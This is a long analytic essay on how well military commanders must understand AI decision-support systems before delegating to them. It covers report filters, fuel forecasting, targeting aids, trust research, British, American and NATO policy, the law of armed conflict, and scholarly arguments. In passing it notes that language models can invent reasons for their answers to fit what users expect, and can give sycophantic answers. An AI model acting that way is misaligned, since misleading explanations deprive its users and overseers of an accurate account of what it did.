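# How much commanders must understand an AI system before delegating decisions to it

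## What commanders delegate, and what it means to understand or trust an AI system

A military decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a person who keeps the authority to decide. Commanders have always had more reports than they could read, and AI has expanded the ways these tools can help. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists uses that include mapping friendly and enemy forces, planning resupply, choosing artillery targets and predicting which machines will need repair. The people who use these systems rarely know in detail how they work. How much they need to know is in dispute, partly because "delegate", "understand" and "trust" can each mean several things.

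### Filtering, recommending and deciding

A brigade headquarters, the staff that runs a force of a few thousand soldiers, might receive thousands of reports a day from patrols, vehicles and sensors. In this example, an AI system reads them all, passes some to the staff and discards the rest. It also tracks fuel and orders more without human approval when a company runs low.

The example is invented, but the US Army is working on most of its parts. Olsen (2026), in *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, describes Next Generation Command and Control, a prototype network that the 4th Infantry Division is testing in exercises. One layer of its software "filters, validates, and prioritizes" incoming data. Another might alert a commander that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours and recommend where to put it beforehand. The network does not yet order the fuel without a person involved, but Olsen lists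 "autonomous resupply orchestration" among the things future exercises should bring. Retailers already automate such orders. Walton College's *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* describes a chain whose software combines sales records, weather and local events and restocks thousands of distribution points by itself.

A system filters when it chooses which information reaches a person, recommends when it proposes an action that a person then accepts or refuses, and decides when the action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes an example of recommending. The 4th Infantry Division has trained models to go through sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander reviews the information and decides whether to order a fire mission.

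Delegation means letting a system's output stand without a person examining each case. The fuel order qualifies, and so does a recommendation that an officer approves unread, whatever the term for it in the procedure. Filtering also qualifies because nobody examines the reports that the system discards, even though a person still makes every decision.

In 2021 the trade publication Breaking Defense described how the US Army's AI task force was building a filter of this kind. The software combines data from several sources to calculate the probability that a contact is real. A decoy is unlikely, for example, if a radar return, a heat source and a picture of a tank all come from one spot. The software then calculates how surprising the contact is. Information theory measures surprise in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over the event's probability, so an event with a one-in-two chance carries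 one bit and an event with a one-in-1,024 chance carries ten. A possible enemy commando team behind the next hill scores high enough to deserve a human's attention even on thin evidence.

Doug Matty, who then ran the task force, defended the approach by arguing that operators in the Army's experiments worked faster when the software removed large numbers of false detections, and that machines have long hidden data from people. A missile-defence radar, for example, may drop anything low and slow because its designers were looking for ballistic missiles. Both points are fair, but an engineer can state exactly what the radar drops, which is seldom possible with a filter trained on examples. An analyst who opens a false alarm also finds nothing there and trusts the system a little less, whereas the staff don't see an important report that the filter discarded. A filter that discards too much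 can therefore look excellent until someone reads a sample of the discards.

Much of what headquarters delegate in this way consists of routine decisions, which are frequent, of a familiar type, and usually do little or reversible harm when wrong. Olsen argues that logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI because its decisions concern readiness and resupply rather than killing. But General Randall Reed, who heads the command that moves the US military's troops and supplies, warns in Lawrence (2026), *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, that enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Even a routine error can do serious harm if many units make it at once. One misdirected fuel truck is a nuisance, but if every company uses the same software, the same error could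 appear in all their orders on the same morning and halt a brigade. An enemy would try to control when this happened.

Military offices are delegating work to AI faster than field headquarters are. Nearly 200 AI bots already run autonomously at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the US military, according to Konkel (2026), *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*. US Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, is more cautious. Its staff watch AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks) as they do routine work, and a governance board decides which agents may continue without supervision. As of October 2026 a human still oversaw all of the agents' work, its commander said in Ceder (2026), *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. He also said that an agent could finish in two days what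 took a support officer six months. At that rate one officer cannot examine each piece of an agent's work, so the pressure to delegate comes as much from the agents' speed as from enthusiasm for them.

### Why a learned model is opaque even to its makers

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rule. If the rule is to order fuel when the tank falls below 30 per cent, anyone who can read the code can find that line, question it and change it. In machine learning, developers instead choose a type of model, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and collect examples, such as past fuel reports together with what each unit went on to burn. A training procedure repeatedly runs the examples through the formula, measures how far each answer is from the true one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The result is a set of numbers, billions of them in a large language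 model, that together give mostly good answers, although nobody wrote a rule and in general no single number represents one.

An AI model is opaque even to its makers, who can print out every number in it and may still be unable to tell a staff officer why it dropped one report and kept another. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", though he thought recent advances had put such understanding within reach. *Reflections on Dario Amodei's Urgency of Interpretability* recounts the explanation given by Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the insides of models, that they are grown rather than built. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, adds that even developers often find it difficult to predict why general-purpose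 models come to behave as they do.

An image classifier and a language model are opaque for the same reason, but the consequences differ. A classifier picks from a short list of labels, such as tank, truck or neither, so a tester can show it 5,000 photographs with known contents and count its mistakes without knowing how it works. The resulting error rate applies only to similar photographs. Probasco and colleagues describe a model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which might not work in Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the circumstances its makers designed and tested it for.

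Those conditions have no obvious limits for a language model, which accepts any text and can produce any text. Probasco and colleagues worry about products whose makers present them as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone, because users will push such a system into tasks that nobody has tested. A language model can also state falsehoods confidently, and when a user asks for its reasons, it can make them up, often to fit what the user expects. The classifier gives no reasons, so it can't mislead users in this way. Language models have become far more capable since 2024, but a better model can still give a reason that played no part in its answer.

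### Three kinds of understanding

People who say that a commander must understand an AI system may mean any of three things, and the fuel system can illustrate each.

Understanding the method means knowing how the system turns inputs into outputs, including its type of model and training data. An officer with this knowledge could explain that the forecast comes from a neural network trained on data from two years of exercises in Colorado, and that its inputs are distance driven, vehicle type, temperature and the last reported fuel level.

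Understanding a system's limits means knowing what it does well, how and how often it fails, and under which conditions. For example, the U.S. Army's maintenance and spare-parts records follow one format down to the individual vehicle, but fuel, water and ammunition lack central databases with standardised entries, according to the Army's *Army Sustainment Enterprise’s Delayed Approach to Data Modernization*. A supply officer who knows this has reason, without any mathematics, to trust a forecast of broken axles more than one of fuel shortages.

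An explanation of an output is the reasons or source data shown for one recommendation. Beside "Bravo Company, 18 hours", the screen might show the last fuel reading, when it was taken and the rate of consumption since, so the officer can see that the reading is nine hours old. Explainable AI refers to techniques that show users why a model gave an output. Some only display the source data, and others try to estimate which inputs affected the result.

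A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who reads a sensible explanation beside every forecast may not know whether one forecast in ten is wrong or one in a thousand. A developer who knows in detail how the network works may never have seen it run in a desert.

The kind of understanding a person needs plausibly depends on their job. An operator at the screen deals with single outputs, so explanations of those outputs are most useful to them, along with enough knowledge of the system's limits to know when to look harder. A commander who allows the system to order fuel by itself is judging a whole class of cases in advance and will never see most of them, so a record of the system's failures is much more useful to them than an explanation of one past order. Testers produce that record, and they need to understand some of the method to know where to look for failures.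 For example, if they know a model was trained only on data from Houston, they can test it on German towns. Developers need to understand the method to repair the system.

Questions about an AI system's method and questions about its limits can overlap. Probasco and colleagues, writing for commanders who may not follow the technical details, suggest questions about the system's scope, its data and the people working with it. One is whether the training data support the system's conclusions. That is strictly a question about method, but it is useful to a commander because of what the answer implies about the system's limits.

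### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary of trust comes largely from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which for decades focused on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controllers. By 2004 there were many findings that seemed to conflict, and Lee and See set out to reconcile them in *Trust in automation*. In some of their cases, people relied too much on machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In other cases, people relied on machines too little. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the benefits.

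Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts the system. People often have one without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a tired officer may use a forecast despite distrusting it because doing the calculations by hand would take all evening.

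Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See point out that trust can match a system's average performance without reflecting how reliability differs between functions or changes from hour to hour. An officer who trusts a system equally on spare parts, fuel and enemy sightings probably trusts it too much or too little on at least one. Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", but officials tend to speak of trust as something to build. In February 2026, the chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency said that AI's development requires a new level of trust between employees and their digital counterparts, which most listeners would take to mean more trust.

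They sorted the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Performance is close to understanding a system's limits and process to understanding its method, while purpose bears on operating conditions. Some of the experiments they reviewed suggest that trust depends a good deal on knowing about failures. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people went on using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Their advice to simplify the algorithms and show users how they operate is less useful now, because it assumes an algorithm that a person could follow, but showing past performance works as well for a neural network as for an autopilot.

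Military researchers adopted this framework with some gaps in it. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that much of the research on trust concerned automation and older rule-based systems rather than AI, and that few US military programmes on AI or autonomy directly studied trust between people and machines. A US National Academies committee judged in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* that people working with AI will outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. A NATO working group that the committee cites asked for freedom of choice, the power and time to change the system's behaviour, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Both lists include prediction, and people can often predict what a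 machine will do from its record without knowing how it works.

### Two error rates

To test whether reliance is appropriate, researchers mainly use two rates. The first is how often a person follows the system's advice when it is wrong. This measures one form of automation bias, but not the other, which is missing something because the machine raised no alert. The second is how often a person rejects the system's advice when it is right. A high rate suggests algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or better than the alternative.

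The rates at which officers follow bad advice and reject good advice each mean little alone. An officer who approves everything never rejects good advice but always follows bad advice. A warning that makes officers warier may lead them to follow bad advice less often but reject good advice more often.

Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, and the officer who checks it follows wrong advice 80 per cent of the time and rejects right advice 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 recommendations, she will on average approve four of the five wrong ones and reject 9.5 of the 95 right ones, making 13.5 mistakes. If she had approved everything unread, she would have made five. Her checking stops one wrong recommendation but also blocks 9.5 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if approving a wrong recommendation does more than 9.5 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That seems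 unlikely for most fuel orders but is easy to believe for fire missions.

A filter does not fit this scheme well. Discarding a report amounts to advice that the report does not matter, and the staff cannot reject that advice because they never see the report. Unless someone checks the discarded reports, the chance of following wrong advice is therefore 100 per cent for those wrongly discarded. Making the staff more sceptical of the reports they do see will not lower that chance.

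## What military policy and law require people to understand

Two kinds of rules apply to armed forces that adopt AI. The law of armed conflict binds every commander who orders an attack, although diplomats drafted most of it long before machine learning. Since 2020, defence ministries and alliances have added policies specific to AI. Most of these policies call for people to understand a system's limits, but most use "appropriate" or a similar word instead of specifying how much understanding is enough. They also cover weapons in much more detail than routine headquarters work, such as ordering fuel and sorting reports.

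### The British procedure

The most detailed public text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to all the ministry's staff, from researchers to end users. Its main clause on understanding requires that AI systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" and that designers build in the means to understand them.

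The clause leaves each project team to decide who must understand a system and how well, using a procedure the ministry prescribes. The team must identify the groups that will deal with the system, analyse what each group does with it, and work out how much each has to understand. For a system that orders fuel, the team might conclude that a supply sergeant needs to know that outdated fuel readings make the forecast unreliable, that the commander needs to know how often this happens, and that neither needs to know what type of model it is. Another team could reach a different conclusion and still comply.

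In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice. Teams must define the conditions a system is meant for and communicate them to operators and the people who own the risk. They must also set performance targets and show that the system meets them. Every model for real use must come with enough information for people to judge the risk of using it, which should include its known errors. JSP 936 mostly treats explanations of outputs as good practice. Models "should" offer them, along with measures of uncertainty that users can follow.

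The ministry's reason is that a learned model's individual decisions may be impossible to explain. It concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," which makes testing critical. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the main clause, which covers outputs as well as systems. The two are consistent only if understanding an output can sometimes mean knowing how often outputs of that kind are wrong.

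The ministry also requires that confidence in a system be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". A unit that treats a fuel forecast as a reminder would therefore need less evidence than one that lets the software send the trucks. But the ministry declines to provide a scale, so an officer cannot look up whether one bad forecast in 50 is acceptable. The closest it comes is to expect that when AI takes over a job such as route planning, the risk of failure will be no greater than when a human did it. To apply that standard, a headquarters would first have to know how often its own planners get routes wrong.

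Another clause concerns systems that give "advice" to an operator. The team should identify what other sources of information the operator has and where they come from, because this shows how much the AI influences the decision. An officer who has a fuel log and radio reports from the drivers can compare a forecast with them, but one who has only the forecast is close to obeying it. The clause works less well for software that filters information, because software that silently drops a report doesn't look like an adviser, and that report may have been the operator's other source.

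The ministry calls training critical for users and for those who decide whether to employ a system, so that they understand its behaviour and limitations and adjust their trust to different conditions. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a specialist should also check its output. But when the ministry published these rules, it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role, and the cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Part 2 of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is more exact. The ministry promised to review Part 1 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. The November 2024 version still appears to be current.

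A set of discussion cards, made with the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, sets out how much people in each role need to understand. According to *How much understanding is sufficient*, operators need practical knowledge of how a system behaves, how it fails and what its limits are. Decision-makers above them need a broader grasp of its capabilities, the strategic risks and the ethics. Developers need the full technical documentation, including the model's architecture and the history of its data. Under this scheme, a commander needs to know much more about the consequences of the system's errors than about its inner workings.

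The cards are meant for discussion within project teams and are not binding. They also set no test, so a superior could hardly fail an officer for lacking "awareness of strategic risks". Another card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems*, presents JSP 936 as informed by a philosophical argument that adaptive weapons require a deeper trust than a good track record can support. This makes the policy sound more demanding than it is, because its clauses on explainable design are mostly recommendations.

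### American policy before and after June 2026

American policy once came closer than British policy to requiring knowledge of how an AI system works. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, that AI should be "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. It also requires data sources and design documents to be open to audit. Read literally, the principle covers much more than a system's limits. But "relevant personnel" could mean engineers and auditors, and the principle provides no way to tell whether a commander's understanding is appropriate.

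The other main text, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also provides for training in how a weapon's autonomy functions and in its capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. Training in how it functions might cover how the system works internally, but a course on how a missile's seeker behaves at night and in rain would probably satisfy the directive.

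On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The Biden memorandum had established governance frameworks for AI in national security, according to AGORA's summary, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

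Under the new policy, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. All four properties describe the system or people's control over it, so a system could have them even if nobody in the headquarters understood why it made a given recommendation. The memorandum does not require systems to be explainable or traceable. It does order a training curriculum on frontier AI, "including its capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security", as well as standard testing methods. The emphasis has therefore moved from how developers built a system to what it can do and how it performs in tests.

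The deadline for the new directive fell on 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no reliable public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can be sure of. The status of the 2020 principles is also uncertain. The department doesn't appear to have withdrawn them, but according to the Arms Control Association, it ordered early in 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and implied that it would reassess earlier restraints. A contract with that term gives the buyer permission to use a model but no information about what the model is fit for.

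A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego 2026). The worry about testing seems well founded, because a policy that requires few explanations depends heavily on tests, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that runs its operational testing by two-thirds.

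The Senate Armed Services Committee took the opposite approach in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would require the military to give controllers adequate monitoring data, let them stop a system, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". A new repository would collect failures and near misses, which could help people understand the systems' limits. The record-keeping requirement would come closer than the other American texts to requiring an explanation of each output, though mostly for investigators afterwards. It is unclear what a record of a neural network's "logic" would contain. Developers could log the inputs, the version of the model and the score it gave each candidate target, but none of those would explain why the model gave those scores. Congress could still change the draft.

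### NATO, the Political Declaration and the United Nations

NATO's first AI strategy, from 2021, includes a principle of "Explainability and Traceability", under which military AI must "be appropriately understandable and transparent". A system could meet this requirement even if the officer using it had never read the manual. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, complains in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that NATO's revised strategy of 2024 recommitted the alliance to its principles but set no goals for explainability.

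Sullivan makes a similar complaint about the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023. The declaration commits them to methods, data sources and documentation that their personnel can audit, and he objects that this covers only what goes into a model. Under another clause, states should train the people who use an AI system, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This clause is more useful to a commander because it specifies who should understand the system, what they should understand about it and for what purpose. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and it includes no way to tell whether the training has worked.

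Drafts before the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons have also included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. These drafts are not binding and deal only with weapons. Requiring such measures is still a promising idea for rule-makers, because an examiner can count how often an officer approves wrong recommendations but would struggle to score her "appropriate understanding". The drafts don't specify what rate of wrong approvals would be too high.

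The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, compares the American, British and NATO formulas on human control, all of which use the word "appropriate". Flexible wording is useful because one policy may have to cover both payroll software and missile guidance, and no fixed standard would suit both. A ministry could still make each project write down its own standard, such as that every operator must be able to name the three most common failures and say what to do about each. The British procedure comes close to this by requiring teams to determine the level of understanding each group needs, but it doesn't require them to test whether anyone has reached it.

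### Whether a commander may act on an output that nobody can explain

The law of armed conflict has no rule on how well people must understand machines. Its main treaty rules on precautions in attack are in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians in an attack, and "constant care" to spare them in military operations generally. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though its own law-of-war manual contains comparable duties. Lawyers disagree about what these rules require when a model recommends a target and nobody can trace how it produced the recommendation.

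Sullivan argues that commanders need an explanation of a model's output to carry out these duties. If a model marks a house as an enemy command post, the commander can hardly verify the target without knowing what information led to the mark or how the model weighed it. The problem is worse when the model marks a civilian who may have joined the fighting, because American naval doctrine then requires an honest determination based on all the relevant facts available, and she may not have them. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against a military advantage that changes as the campaign does. Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. If a model did the weighing, she would lose control of the judgement without seeing how.

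This is a good argument for giving commanders the basis of a recommendation, but a much weaker one for teaching them how a neural network works. A screen that showed the intercepted calls and drone footage behind the mark would meet much of Sullivan's demand. It would leave out how the model weighed that evidence, which is far harder to show, but the commander may not need to know. If she sends another drone to look at the house, she is verifying the target herself, and the model's reasons matter about as little as an anonymous informant's. They matter a great deal when she has no other source, so the British advice to identify alternative sources seems to be a legal safeguard as well as good management.

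William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume the systems the state issues to them comply with the law, because the state must decide whether a system is lawful to acquire. He extends this to AI that supports human decisions, which he says commanders may lawfully use, however opaque it is, within the constraints the state has set for it. Testers and reviewers must deal with the opacity instead. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds that depend on the use, so a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a score of ten out of ten.

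Boothby acknowledges that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in war with disastrous results. He asks whether good test results are enough, given that risk, and gives no firm answer. He notes that people make mistakes too, but others can usually identify a human mistake and learn from it, which may be impossible with a model. His requirements for testers are also hard to meet. They need a complete list of the things that can make a system go wrong, from enemy hacking to sycophancy (giving users the answers they seem to want), and they must check whether the system reliably warns the operator when it is not working as designed. If no tester can do all that, commanders have less reason for their assumption than Boothby's account implies.

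A review covers the weapon, while the duty to verify applies to each attack. A soldier issued a lawful rifle must still look at what he is aiming at. Likewise, a reviewer may approve a targeting model that is right 95 times in 100, but an officer who receives a recommendation must still do what is feasible to find out whether it is wrong. Boothby and Sullivan are therefore partly answering different questions. Boothby gives the better account of whether a commander may switch the system on, and Sullivan gives the better account of what the commander must do before acting on one of its outputs.

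Even Boothby's commander has to understand the system's limits. The law protects her assumption only within the constraints of the review, so she must know those constraints and notice when the system's use falls outside them. If testers approved a model for spotting vehicles in open desert and her brigade moves into a city, the intended circumstances of use have changed, and Boothby thinks the force then needs new legal advice. She can recognize the change without knowing how the model works, but someone must have told her that it was approved for open desert.

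How much checking the law requires will depend largely on the word "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. A crew under rocket fire may have only seconds to check a recommendation, while a planning cell choosing targets for next week cannot claim that it lacked time. The case is harder when a headquarters adopted AI to work faster and then has no time to verify its output, because it seems wrong for an army to reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

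### The gap over routine staff work

Most decisions that a headquarters delegates fall outside this debate. An officer who orders fuel has no target to verify, and a state is unlikely to treat fuel-forecasting software as a weapon that needs legal review. The commander Boothby describes can rely on that review, but the supply officer probably has no equivalent and depends on whatever policy requires.

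On paper, policy covers commanders who use AI to inform their decisions. The Political Declaration is about military AI in general, including decision support. The UK Ministry of Defence lists logistics planning, task allocation and developing courses of action among the uses that JSP 936 covers. JSP 936 excludes common office tools where the risk from the resulting material is low, though users must still check the output. That exception could prove wide, because a general-purpose assistant that summarises the morning's reports looks like an office tool and seems low-risk, even though it could leave out an important report.

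The detailed American requirements, by contrast, apply to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system itself, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. Even that definition would leave out software for supplies and paperwork. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This is clerical work, but classifying information too low could expose a source, and classifying it too high could keep a warning from the unit that needs it. Official attention remains mostly on weapons. In December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal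 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Lighter rules for routine work are sensible until a whole brigade depends on the same forecast, and a rule that applies only to weapons does not cover that change. The British requirement that confidence match reliance covers it better, because it requires more evidence as soon as a unit stops checking the orders.

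## Arguments over whether a commander must understand the method

The rules rarely define "appropriate" understanding, so philosophers, officers and defence researchers have argued over what a commander needs to know. Some think she must understand why a system acts as it does. Others think a good record and long practice are enough, or that the best advice will be impossible to explain anyway. Still others think reliability is the wrong measure once a machine writes plans. Most of these arguments concern weapons or campaign plans, so they need some adjustment to apply to a filter that sorts the morning's reports.

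### Foreseeing failure in new circumstances

The philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks base their case for understanding on two kinds of trust, which they call thin and thick in a set of slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Soldiers have thin trust in a truck because it is predictable, and for that they need to know only what it will do. They have a deeper, thick trust in one another, because battle keeps producing situations that no training covered, and a soldier can then predict a comrade only by knowing what he values and believes.

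Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that a commander needs to know why an autonomous weapon acts as it does, which they describe as understanding its "values, beliefs, and dispositions". Danks said in an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, that whoever deploys such a weapon will be responsible if it fails, so a commander has to foresee its failures. A good record lets her do so only in circumstances like those in which the weapon has already been used. War produces other circumstances, and the weapon may respond to them in new ways. Roff and Danks thought that military procurement and training at the time gave soldiers no way to learn why a system acts as it does.

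Knowing why a system acts is different from knowing how a neural network does its arithmetic. Danks wants to know what the system prioritises and which actions are open to it. Suppose the developers of a fuel-ordering system penalised it ten times as heavily for letting a company run out of fuel as for sending one truck too many. A commander who knows this can expect the system to over-order when its estimate of demand is uncertain, even in a desert where nobody has tested it. Knowing the penalties means knowing only a small part of the method, which an instructor could teach in a minute.

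Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, give another reason to examine how a system works. They study mission planning at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. Bayesian optimisation, a technique for improving planning systems by trial and error, often assumes that small changes in the inputs lead to small changes in the result. That may hold in an exercise, where fuel use rises gently with distance. In a war, the loss of a bridge could force every truck onto a mountain road, and fuel use would jump. Tests on exercise data would not reveal the problem, but an engineer who knew about the assumption could predict it.

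Lindelauf and Meerveld want armed forces to employ people with this expertise, and suggest contracts that keep a company's system closed to the market but open to government auditors. They also want everyone in the organisation to know something about AI. But they leave open how much explanation a commander needs.

The main difficulty for this position is that understanding the method often doesn't help predict what the system will do. Even developers often fail to predict a large model's behaviour, so a commander with a week's training will hardly do better. Explanations of single outputs may not solve the problem. Lindelauf and Meerveld report that even for a fairly narrow task such as spotting objects in images, explainability often gets worse when the data change, which is when Danks's commander would most need it.

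A defender of this requirement can reply that the institution must understand the method, and that its engineers can give the commander a short list of the system's assumptions and priorities. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that the commander herself must understand the method.

For a routine filter, the list would include what the developers counted as an important report when they trained it. If the developers learned their priorities in a war of tank columns, the filter may discard reports of small drones. The standard is much harder to meet for an operational plan, because every campaign is new in some respect. Before approving a plan, the commander would need to know, for example, how many casualties the system treated as acceptable to gain a day. If nobody could tell her, Roff and Danks's reasoning suggests she should not use the plan.

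### Familiarity instead of explanation

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood agrees that using a system responsibly requires predicting when it will work and when it will fail, but denies that people need explanations to do this. He argues that people learn to predict animals and machines by working with them, often without being able to say how they do it, and that explanations add little in combat and may mislead. He concludes that armed forces should pair people closely with particular systems, and that explanations are mainly useful to designers and fault investigators.

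Wood's chief example is his dog, Buddy. Wood can tell six kinds of sniffing apart, including one that means there is food nearby and the lead should go on at once. A stranger with a written description of all six would still not know what "faster than usual" looked like. An animal psychologist could say more about why dogs behave as they do, but Wood expects a dog's handler to predict its behavior better. He thinks the same is true of combat-dog handlers and of pilots who sense that something is wrong with an aircraft.

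Wood argues that an explanation short enough to read in a fight will probably leave out the factor that matters, while a full one would take too long and might require a degree in computer science. Explanations can also be uninformative. He cites a case in which a heat map showing the parts of a photograph that a model treated as evidence of a husky was almost identical to the map showing its evidence of a flute. He also worries that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality, and that operators who can read one system's explanations will believe they can run any similar system.

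Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses the comparison with dogs to propose that AI systems have handlers. A handler would join the system while developers were still training it, learn what data they used, watch its mistakes and try to "break" it. The handler would then go with it into the field, help repair it afterwards and answer for what it does. Wood also lists ways the comparison fails. One error can spread through a network to many machines, an enemy can poison the training data, and a model cannot be sincere. Soldiers may also grow too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

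Wood disagrees with Roff and Danks about what trust is, but both sides would design much the same training course. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity alone may not make people better at prediction, and that they also need some technical knowledge. His handler, who knows the training data and how developers correct mistakes, understands a fair part of the method. Roff and Danks had already suggested specialist handlers, training alongside the whole unit, and a new way of developing and buying systems so that everyone understands them.

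The weak point of Wood's argument is that AI systems may not meet the conditions that familiarity needs. A dog's handler usually sees a mistake as it happens, gets hundreds of chances to learn, and works with the same dog from month to month. A company can replace a model overnight, and a handler's feel for the old version may then do more harm than good. A language model also gives few warning signs when it is wrong. Wood could reply that the army should freeze each version until the handlers have retrained, and that handlers can see many failures quickly by trying to break the system. That would work for software the army controls, but less well for a model that a company runs and updates on its own servers.

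A filter handles thousands of reports a day, so a handler could learn well how it behaves, but only if she reads some of the reports it discards. She could also add reports whose importance she already knows and see which ones get through.

Operational plans give a handler far less practice. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, note that financial firms see the results of their trades constantly, while armed forces fight only now and then. Even then, the results of a decision take time to appear and have many other causes. A handler who has watched a planning system through 40 exercises knows how it performs in exercises, but not necessarily how it would perform in war.

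Balis and O'Neill nevertheless agree with Wood about explanation, with a condition. They write that demanding a high level of explainability "is not a permanent solution" and that it prevents the use of the more powerful kinds of AI. Rigorous testing may be enough to justify using a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, but without adequate testing the trust would be blind. They divide trust in a military AI system into five parts, which concern the purpose of using it, its data, its process, its outputs and the organisation around it. They multiply these parts together, so trust is zero if any part is zero.

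They also recommend strengthening the other parts to rely less on trust in the process, but because their formula multiplies the parts together, this achieves little when that trust is low. If trust in the process is 0.2 and every other part is 1, the total is still 0.2. Nobody can measure trust on such a scale, so the formula is only a metaphor, but it fits their advice badly. A sum would fit better, as would a rule that good test results can substitute for knowledge of the process.

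### Advice that may be too good to explain

Wood thinks commanders can do without explanations. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, think insisting on them could lose a war. They begin with General Ulysses S. Grant, who in 1863 planned to march deep into enemy territory, cut loose from his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look as wrong to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman.

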